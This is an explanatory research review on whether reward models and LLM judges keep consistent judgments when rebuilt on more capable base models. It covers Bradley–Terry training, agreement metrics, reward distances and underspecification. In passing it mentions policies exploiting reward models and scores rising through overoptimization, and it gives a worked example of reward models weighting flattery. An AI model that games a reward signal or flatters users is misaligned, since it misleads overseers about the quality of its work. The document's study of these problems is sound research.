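# Do preference and reward models keep consistent judgments as the underlying model grows more capable?

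## What is a reward model, and how does it learn to judge?

A reward model is a language model trained to score answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Training raises that number for the kind of answer people preferred and lowers it for the kind they rejected. Some laboratories call it a preference model. Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

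Developers use reward models because training requires far more judgments than people can give. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used about half a million prompts to train an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic. Another language model wrote nearly three quarters of those prompts, and a preference model scored the assistant's replies.

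Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. When a better base model becomes available, they usually build a new reward model from it, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the new reward model will make the same judgments as the old one.

### From comparisons to a single number

A reward model learns from a set of comparisons. In Bai and colleagues' project, hired workers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate exercise, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike, however strong the preference. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and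 "harmful" meant.

These labels are judgments, and people disagree about them. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a labeller may favour an answer because it is long, or favour a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Labels can also come from other models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of eight billion parameters on labels from much smaller ones, and each label was a probability rather than a single choice.

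Developers next replace the language model's output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The new layer computes a weighted sum of that internal state to produce a single number, usually read at the last token, when the network has processed the whole answer. The other layers start out unchanged. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a typical case. The team started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model with 72 billion parameters, added the single-number layer and trained the model on the preference data for one pass. Longer training gave worse results.

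The training rule comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B, both answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the reward model in effect predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. If the scores were equal, the prediction would be 50%.

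Training compares this prediction with the person's actual choice. It reduces a quantity called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training also adjusts the two scores almost three times as strongly if they chose B, with a push of 0.73 compared with 0.27 for A. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently hardly change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

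Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same 0.73. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, meaning the best version of the model that writes the answers. A raw score therefore has no meaning by itself. If an old reward model gave an answer 1.2 and its successor gives it 3.7, this isn't evidence that the standard has changed. We can compare reward models by which of two answers they score higher and, with more care, by how much. The margin needs more care because doubling all the scores in the example would raise the probability from 0.73 to 0.88 without changing which answer wins.

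The comparisons also cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. In an example from Bai and colleagues that falls outside this fraction, someone asks how the American presidential election works. One reply admits that it does not know and suggests a web search. The other is fluent but wrong, claiming that there are 270 electors and that 250 votes are needed to win, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. Their preference models strongly favoured the wrong reply. The researchers suspect this happened because people wrote both replies, while the training data contained only text written by language models. On unfamiliar text, a reward model's judgment depends on how the network generalises from its training, which depends in part on the base model.

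### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers per prompt on seven standard tests. Reward models that did well on the paper's own benchmark, where the task is mostly to find the one right answer among four, also tended to pick better answers here (a correlation of 0.87). Best-of-N uses only the top-ranked answer, so two reward models that agree on the best answer but rank the other fifteen quite differently would give the user the same result.

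Reinforcement learning uses the scores more heavily. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to run freely, this would favour any text that happens to score well, good or bad. So developers usually subtract a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In plain words, it is a charge for moving away from the model that the policy started as:

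reward used in training = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model).

If the policy has become ten times as likely to give an answer as it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main training experiments, which makes the penalty about 0.12, small next to a score difference of 1. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence.

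Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Its effect varies in practice. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary at that strength. With or without the penalty, a reward model's score can keep rising after the answers have stopped getting better, a failure known as overoptimization.

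### Judges without a score layer

Much of the evidence on consistency concerns two other kinds of judge. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers, and it gives its verdict in words. When those verdicts are used as training reward, the judge is usually called a generative reward model. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) receives a conversation and two candidate replies. It writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each reply, scores each for helpfulness, and then ranks them.

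Some LLM judges are ordinary chat models with a suitable prompt, and others are also trained on preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a judge by reinforcement learning on human preference data, on the grounds that generative reward models handle new material better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit. The prompt is also part of the judge. Malik and colleagues asked LLM judges either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each one separately, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. When developers replace the model underlying a judge that has had no preference training, only the prompt carries over, and there are no labelled comparisons to keep the judge's standard the same.

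An implicit reward needs no judge at all, only two language models and their probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the training objective with the KL penalty. For any reward r, mathematics gives the ideal policy under that objective: take the starting model's probability for each answer y to a prompt x, multiply it by e^(r(x, y)/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Running the equation backwards gives the reward in terms of the two models:

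r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting, or reference, model. The last term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. So an answer has a high implicit reward if training made it much more likely. Suppose training made answer A four times as probable and answer B half as probable, and β is 0.5. The rewards are 0.69 and −0.35, the difference is 1.04, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 0.74 probability of being preferred.

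Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train a policy directly on comparisons, without building a separate reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use it to measure how two models differ. They note that, under mild conditions, the formula applies to any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other, and gives the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw ratio can be enormous for strings that neither model would write, so they weight it by the average of the two models' probabilities. An implicit reward is defined by its two models, so a change in either can change its judgments.

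### Why developers rebuild the judge

The underlying model changes in practice in three ways.

- **A larger or better base.** NVIDIA's first Nemotron-Cascade judge was a score model on a 72-billion-parameter base. Its successor, a few months later, was a generative reward model on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. Size, model generation and type of judge all changed at once.
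- **Another round of training.** Bai and colleagues updated their preference models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time they mixed new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new model, instead of continuing with the last. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a slower version of the same thing. Its judge started from the same Qwen3 model as the one for Nemotron 3 Nano, but the team added newer human preference data and trained the judge to follow written principles.
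- **A new release.** Developers who publish reward models, or rent out LLM judges, replace them with new versions, and anyone who relies on the old one has to decide whether to switch. Skywork, which publishes open reward models, has released several on Llama 3.1 8B. The original scores 73.1 on RewardBench 2, and a later release, V2, scores 84.1.

The choice of base model affects a reward model's accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) built reward models from 40 different chat models, training them all on the same preference data. Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best base of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%. Skills also carry over from the base. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, which is known for mathematics,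 did better on mathematical questions than Llama-based ones ten times as large.

The policy also changes as it trains. It begins to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which makes the scores less trustworthy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that one would ideally retrain the reward model after every policy update. That would take far too much computation, so the paper's method retrains it at intervals. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) likewise proposes updating the reward model once for every two policy updates.

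A new policy may also need a new reward model, even if the old one is good. Malik and colleagues trained a policy against 17 different reward models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were trained from different starting models, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. They recommend training a new reward model with a good one's recipe rather than reusing the finished model. This may not apply to every kind of reward model, since NVIDIA trains its Nemotron models with reward models built on Qwen.

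All these reasons concern how useful the new judge is. They don't show how closely its verdicts match the old ones, and a benchmark average can hide the changes. Skywork also released two versions of a reward model built on Gemma 2 27B, and their averages in Malik and colleagues' results are nearly the same, at 75.8 and 75.3. But the second version is about three points better on factual accuracy and on safety, and about three points worse on mathematics and on following precise instructions. Given the number of prompts in each category, at least forty results must have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some of them might have changed anyway if Skywork had retrained the first version with another random seed.

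Testing for consistency requires keeping the prompts and answers fixed, so that only the judge differs, and then checking whether the verdict on each comparison changes and whether any change is an improvement.

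## How can one tell whether two reward models agree?

The simplest test is to give both models the same pairs of answers and measure their agreement, which is the share of pairs where they pick the same answer. Unlike accuracy, agreement can be measured without correct labels. Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree often.

### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Suppose two reward models each pick the right answer on 80 of 100 pairs. If they fail on the same 20 pairs, they agree on all 100, because each pair has only one wrong choice. If their failures have no pairs in common, they agree on 60. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%.

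*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used this calculation to compare people with image-recognition networks. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks shared many errors with one another but hardly more with people than chance would produce. The paper cautions that two systems using the same strategy will make similar errors, but similar errors don't prove that the strategy is the same. For example, if the longer answer in every test pair happened to be the correct one, a reward model that favors factual accuracy would agree with one that favors length on the whole test, but they would disagree on pairs where the shorter answer was correct.

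A rise in accuracy doesn't show whether two reward models agree either. If a new model is right on 85 pairs and the old one on 80, the new one may have corrected five verdicts and introduced no errors. It may also have corrected 20 and introduced 15 errors, which makes 35 changed verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for the general problem that accuracy alone can't identify why results move after a change of judge. To compare judges, they use the McNemar test, which considers only the pairs that exactly one of the two judges gets right and checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would explain. This is a good test of whether the new judge is better, but it can't establish that the two judges agree, since 15 corrected verdicts and 15 new errors would give no sign of a difference.

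### Agreement beyond chance

Since two unrelated models with 80% accuracy already agree on 68% of pairs, raw agreement can look impressive when it isn't. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 84% of pairs, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent errors would give, and 1 means complete agreement. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two accuracies are equal, κ is the share of responses one model would have to copy from the other, answering independently on the rest, to produce the observed agreement. Here, copying half the responses and agreeing on 68% of the rest gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84.

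The value of κ depends on how we estimate chance agreement. The calculation above estimates it from how often each model is right. We could instead use how often each model picks the first answer. If both do so half the time, chance agreement is 50% and the same data give a κ of 0.68. Published values of κ are comparable only if chance agreement was estimated the same way.

Kappa can also be well below 1 when a new model only corrects its predecessor's mistakes. Suppose the old model is right on 80% of pairs and the new one is right on 90% and makes no new mistakes. Agreement is 90%, the highest possible with those accuracies, but chance agreement is 74%, so κ is only 0.62. If exactly one of the models is perfect, κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined. Klein and colleagues recommend test items on which the reference is right exactly half the time,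 because κ then equals the share of copied responses even when the accuracies differ. For reward models, these would be pairs that the old model gets right half the time. Such a set would contain far more hard pairs than ordinary use does, so raw agreement on it would need to be treated separately.

Small samples also make estimates of κ imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. They estimated the interval by bootstrapping, which means they drew 400 items at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, recalculated κ, and did this many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

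### Comparing whole rankings

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning use more than two answers per prompt, so comparing rankings is often more useful. Kendall's tau (τ) counts the pairs of answers that the two models order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Suppose the old model ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the new one ranks them A, C, B, D. The models disagree only on the order of B and C, which is one of six pairs, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

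If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two reward models rank in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a mean τ of 0.55 between different reward models, which corresponds to opposite rankings on a little over a fifth of pairs.

Tau gives the same weight to a swap at the top of the ranking as to one at the bottom. Swapping A and B would also give 0.67, and so would swapping C and D, but only the first swap would change the answer that best-of-four selection returns. A developer who uses only the top answers should also count how often the two models choose different ones.

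Answers should be ranked only against other answers to the same prompt. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) ranks 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and averages τ over the prompts.

### Comparing the scores themselves

Correlating two reward models' scores is an unreliable test of whether they agree, even though scores contain more information than verdicts. Each model can add its own constant for every prompt, and use its own scale, without changing any verdict. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use.

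Two reward models' scores can be highly correlated even when the models disagree about which answer to each prompt is better. Suppose the old model scores two answers to one prompt 1 and 2, and two answers to another prompt 11 and 12, while the new model scores the same four answers 2, 1, 12 and 11. The correlation is 0.98, yet both rankings are reversed. The correlation is high because of the large score gap between the prompts, which doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt scores higher.

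Standardising each model's scores across all prompts would not help, because it removes one overall shift and scale but not a separate shift for each prompt. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) rescales each reward model's scores this way, to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measures how different the two distributions are. Comparing distributions also ignores which answer received which score. In the example, both models produce the same four numbers, so this method would show no difference between them.

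Researchers in reinforcement learning had already worked on this problem for agents that move through an environment step by step. There, a reward function R gives a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if

R_B(s, a, s′) = λ × R_A(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ greater than 0.

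Here λ changes the scale, Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The Φ terms, known as potential shaping, cancel along a path except for the starting state's term, so they don't change the best policy. For a reward model, we can treat the prompt as the starting state and the whole answer as one action that ends the task. Shaping then just adds a constant to the rewards for each prompt.

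Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes shaping. In the one-step case, this means subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and computes √((1 − ρ) / 2). The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In the four-answer example, the formula gives 0.10 for the raw scores and 1, the correct distance, after we subtract each prompt's average.

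Gleave and colleagues compare rewards directly because trained policies can hide a disagreement. Suppose a user ranks three options A, B, C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on either reward goes to A. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice. The paper proves that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much a policy optimal for one can lose when measured by the other. The guarantee requires the distance to cover the situations that both policies reach.

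*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances that also removes differences that can't matter given where each action leads, then divides each reward function by its size and measures how far apart the results are. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and sharing the best policy is not enough. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a large distance means some harmful disagreement exists. The paper proves that EPIC lacks such bounds when the loss is measured relative to the range of results that policies can achieve. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

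These guarantees are hard to carry over to language. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC exactly requires every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, so any estimate must come from a sample. A sample of the old policy's answers may miss the answers that a policy trained on the new reward model would write. Sampling also adds error. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, although the estimates still put their four test cases in the right order. An LLM judge that only picks the better answer also gives no scores to standardise.

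Distance from a trusted reward doesn't measure a reward's usefulness either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) repeatedly redesigned rewards for simulated control tasks, which improved the policies but didn't bring the rewards closer to a reference reward, as measured by EPIC distance. The rank correlation between this distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other.

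Verdicts and rankings within each prompt are the safer basis for comparing reward models. Standardised scores are worth adding when the size of the margins matters.

### Three ways in which a judge can change

Even a good measure of disagreement leaves open what to do about it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, address this with a model of how a judge produces a score:

score = g(w·z + b).

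Here z lists the judge's assessments of an answer on separate criteria, w gives each criterion's weight, and b is a constant. The function g turns the weighted total into the reported score, and a higher total always gives a higher score. A new version of the judge can differ in b, w or g.

Suppose an old judge rates answers by giving accuracy a weight of two thirds and clarity a weight of one third. Answer A gets 9 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, B gets 6 and 9, and C gets 3 for both.

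| Judge | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Origin moved (b rises by 1) | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Order changed (weights swapped) | 7 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Resolution lost (g nearly flat, scores rounded) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the mildest case, the new model's scores all shift by the same amount. This doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so it matters only where a fixed threshold applies. For example, if every score rises by 1 and a developer accepts answers that score at least 8, an answer that used to score 7 now passes. The developer can correct for the shift by subtracting 1 from the new scores or raising the threshold to 9.

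Calibration can't correct a changed ranking. If a fourth answer, D, scores 8 on both criteria, the old judge gives A and D both an 8, but the judge with swapped weights gives A a 7 and D an 8. No rule can convert an old score of 8 into the correct new score for both answers. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the new weights aren't a multiple of the old ones and the answers are varied enough, some pairs must change order, so no rule that preserves the order of the old scores can reproduce the new ranking. The options are to rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.

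Calibration cannot help a judge that has lost resolution, because its scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones. The developer should withhold such a judge, even though it may still write sensible comments about each answer. A reward model that returns scores with many decimal places would rarely produce exact ties, so the warning sign would instead be margins too small to matter.

Zhang and Yang suggest checking for these changes with about 200 calls on "anchors", fixed items of the kind that the judge will assess, including some known to be sound and some known to be flawed. The first check is for lost resolution, which means that more than half the scores fall on a single value or that the scores barely separate sound items from flawed ones. The second check is whether the order of the items has changed, and the third is how many accept-or-reject decisions have changed, with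 10% as the limit. The thresholds are a proposal, because Zhang and Yang set them by convention after seeing much of their data.

For simplicity, the model assumes that both versions make the same assessments z and differ only in how they combine and report them. But a judge built on a stronger base model may detect a factual error that its predecessor missed, which changes z itself. From the scores alone, we might not be able to distinguish this more accurate assessment from a change of weights, which reflects a different standard.

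### The noise floor

Two runs of the same LLM judge can disagree because LLM judges usually generate their verdicts with some randomness. If a judge gives its usual verdict on each pair 90% of the time, two runs will disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. A developer who ran the old judge once and the new one once could mistake this disagreement for a change in standards. Taking the majority verdict from three runs of each judge would reduce it to about 5%.

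This background disagreement is the noise floor, and only changes larger than it count as drift. When Zhang and Yang check for changes in order, they count a change as drift only if the τ between the old and new versions is lower than the τ each version reaches against itself on a second run. This precaution matters because one of their judges reached a τ of only 0.34 against itself.

A reward model with fixed weights normally gives the same text the same score. Its noise comes from random choices in training, such as the starting values of the score layer and the order of the data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained a reward model on Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model, using about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the language model and trained ten score layers in parallel on the same data. The variance of the ten scores for a single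 answer averaged above 4, a typical spread of about 2 points. The margins between preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially, so the layers differed by more than a constant.

That result shows that the scores are noisy, but not how often the noise changes which answer wins. Ten layers that used different scales would produce varying margins even if they all picked the same winners. The layers also shared one frozen language model, so the experiment leaves out variation from retraining the whole network. Measuring how often the winner changes requires training the complete model several times and counting the pairs on which the resulting models pick different answers.

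Suppose two such runs of the old recipe disagree on 9% of pairs, while the old and new reward models disagree on 12%. With 400 test pairs, the standard error of that 3-percentage-point difference is about 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 4,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.7 points, and the difference would be hard to dismiss as chance. Even then, two runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs.

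A developer who replaces one published reward model with another will see every changed verdict, whatever caused it. But to attribute the changes to a larger base model, researchers need several training runs at each size, and must also show that models of different sizes disagree more than models of the same size do.

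## Why would a better base model change the judgments at all?

Two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and still judge new answers by different standards, because the comparisons show which answer people preferred but seldom why. If longer answers also tend to be better in the training data, the data alone can't determine whether the model learns to reward length or quality. The base model likely affects which one it learns, because it supplies the features from which the reward model computes its score.

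### A worked example

A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the base model's features:

r(answer) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Real models have thousands of features, few of them with simple names, but suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of just three: length, correctness and flattery of the user. In every training pair, the preferred answer is higher by 1 on each feature, and the training target is a score difference of 1. Any weights that add up to 1 achieve this, including a weight of 1 on correctness and 0 on the others.

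The model's final weights depend on the training procedure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) note in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that if only the last layer learns and its weights start at zero, gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting weights, reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here, that solution divides the weight equally among the features that the base model represents.

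Now take a new pair in which answer A leads answer B by 1 on length and flattery but trails by 1.5 on correctness.

| Features represented | Learned weights | Score of A minus score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | +1 | A |
| Length, correctness | 1/2 each | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 | B |
| Length, correctness, flattery | 1/3 each | 0.33 − 0.5 + 0.33 = +0.17 | A |

The verdict reverses twice, although all three models fit the training data perfectly. If people wanted correctness, the first improvement in the base model corrected the verdict and the second made it wrong again. The most capable model gives the same verdict as the least capable one, but for a different reason.

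The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the difference grows, instead of reaching its minimum at a difference of exactly 1. The winners stay the same, though, because all the features differ by the same amount in every training pair, so each training step raises their weights equally.

Two base models can disagree even if they represent the same three features. Suppose the numbers for correctness vary twice as widely in one model. The preferred answers then lead by 2 on that feature, and the smallest weights that fit are 1/3 on correctness and 1/6 on each of the others. On the new pair, A's lead is 1/6 − 1 + 1/6 = −0.67, so B wins. Features that vary more get more influence because a small weight on them changes the score a lot.

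Better data would lead every model that represents correctness to prefer B. This would happen if the training data included one more pair, in which the preferred answer scores 1 higher on correctness and the two answers score the same on length and flattery. Those models would then put all their weight on correctness and prefer B by 1.5. The length-only model cannot fit the added pair and would still prefer A.

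The example simplifies in two ways. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change as well as the weights. And an 8-billion-parameter model typically has about four thousand features at its last layer, while preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of comparisons, so the score layer alone may have a single best solution. But if two features nearly always rise together in the data, their separate weights remain poorly determined, and training billions of parameters again allows a huge number of solutions. Which solution training reaches matters in practice. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reward models with implicit rewards, using the same language model, data and loss. The implicit rewards often generalised worse, especially when the wording of the answers changed.

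### What comparisons can settle

A reward function is partially identifiable if other reward functions would have produced exactly the same data, no matter how much was collected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave. It counts ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use.

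Unlimited comparisons would determine the rewards almost completely. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the share who prefer answer A to answer B shows how far apart the two scores are, whereas error-free comparisons would reveal only their order. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of everything that can happen in an environment leave only two things undetermined: potential shaping, which cancels out of the comparisons, and the rewards for situations that never arise. For language models, this implies that if people compared all possible answers often enough, every base model capable of fitting the results would produce the same judgments.

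Real datasets fall far short of that. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, treat each comparison as one row in a table that has a column for every possible combination of prompt and answer. The columns vastly outnumber the rows, so many solutions fit equally well. Their smallest example has one prompt and three possible answers. One label marks the first answer as better than the second, and another marks the reverse. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy through its implicit reward, then requires only that the first two answers be equally probable. A policy that gives each of them 50% fits perfectly, but so does one that puts almost all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

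Skalse and colleagues point out that when a learned reward is used in an environment with very different situations, it depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. They also prove a stronger result for rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour. Even if the new environment differs only in how it responds to certain actions, rewards that fit the old data can take any values for those actions. The proof doesn't cover rewards learned from comparisons, but the general point about inductive bias applies to a reward model scoring a new policy's unfamiliar answers. Much of a reward model's inductive bias comes from its base model.

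D'Amour and colleagues studied the practical counterpart, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on unseen data from the usual source but behave differently elsewhere. In one test, they built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, using different representatives from clusters of strongly correlated variants. The models did about equally well on British people, the group they were trained on, but their results varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so a developer could not have found the models that transfer well by picking the ones that did best on British people.

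Another of their examples is a network with a fixed, random first layer, in which only the last layer learns, much like a score layer on a frozen base model. Two such networks with different first layers had practically the same error on familiar data. The researchers then computed a small shift in the inputs designed to increase one network's error. The shift roughly tripled that network's error and barely affected the other's. Each network was vulnerable to a different shift, which depended on its features.

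Random features are a crude substitute for a pretrained language model, so this doesn't show how much two real base models would differ. Researchers have tested that more directly with reward models whose base models differ only in their random pretraining seed.

### When the concepts themselves change

A better model may also divide the world up differently, so that a standard expressed in the old model's terms no longer has a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for an agent whose goal was defined in an ontology (a model of what the world consists of) that it later replaces. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum theory in which atoms aren't basic objects, it can no longer use the old definition to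 work out which states are good.

De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into states in the old one, then applying the old goal. A new state might correspond to one old state with 70% probability and another with 30%. He looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both for the effects of actions and for what the agent will observe. To test a pair on the effect of an action, one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction.

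In the paper's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that there are five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best translation from ten runs of a simple search program, the new right end corresponds to the old right end, so the agent's goal stays the same. The new middle square, which has no single counterpart in the old model, corresponds about equally to the two old inner squares.

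The middle square shows how a goal can become ambiguous. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give full value to the new second square and about half value to the middle one, but the original goal doesn't determine whether the middle square should get any credit.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, it takes too much computation for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The search also found several different solutions depending on where it started.

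Developers train the new reward model on labelled comparisons instead of translating the old standard directly, and those comparisons fix the standard only at certain points. Suppose the old base model has a single feature for confident answers, while the new one distinguishes justified confidence from bluffing. Labels that generally favour confident answers don't determine how the new reward model should treat bluffing, unless some of the comparisons separate the two.

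Some concepts should survive a change of model better than others. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. In the simplest exact case, we must be able to work out the concept from either of two sets of observations, and once we know it, neither set can help us predict the other. The temperature of a gas roughly meets this condition, since a thermometer at either end of the room would measure it. So the goal in de Blanc's example might survive even though its definition in terms of atoms doesn't. But natural latents don't always exist, and it is an open question whether "helpful" or "harmless" comes close to being one.

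### Why better representations might bring judges together

The opposing argument is that a stronger base model should represent the world more as people do, which should make people's standards easier to learn. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a household robot that is penalized for stealing candy. If the robot groups actions as its owner does, it will also avoid other actions the owner considers harmful, but otherwise it may draw the wrong lesson. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper derives that a learner's errors on new cases grow steadily as its similarity judgments diverge from its teacher's.

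The experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay after a taxi ride. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another. A simple learning program tried 25 of the actions over 1,000 steps, receiving rewards based on the morality ratings, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The program used fixed similarity scores from each of 20 language models in turn and couldn't form its own representations.

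The program tended to choose more moral actions from an unseen set when the model's similarity scores matched people's more closely (a rank correlation of 0.63). The same pattern held for eight of the nine other standards the researchers tested, including honesty and fairness, but not for the difficulty of an action.

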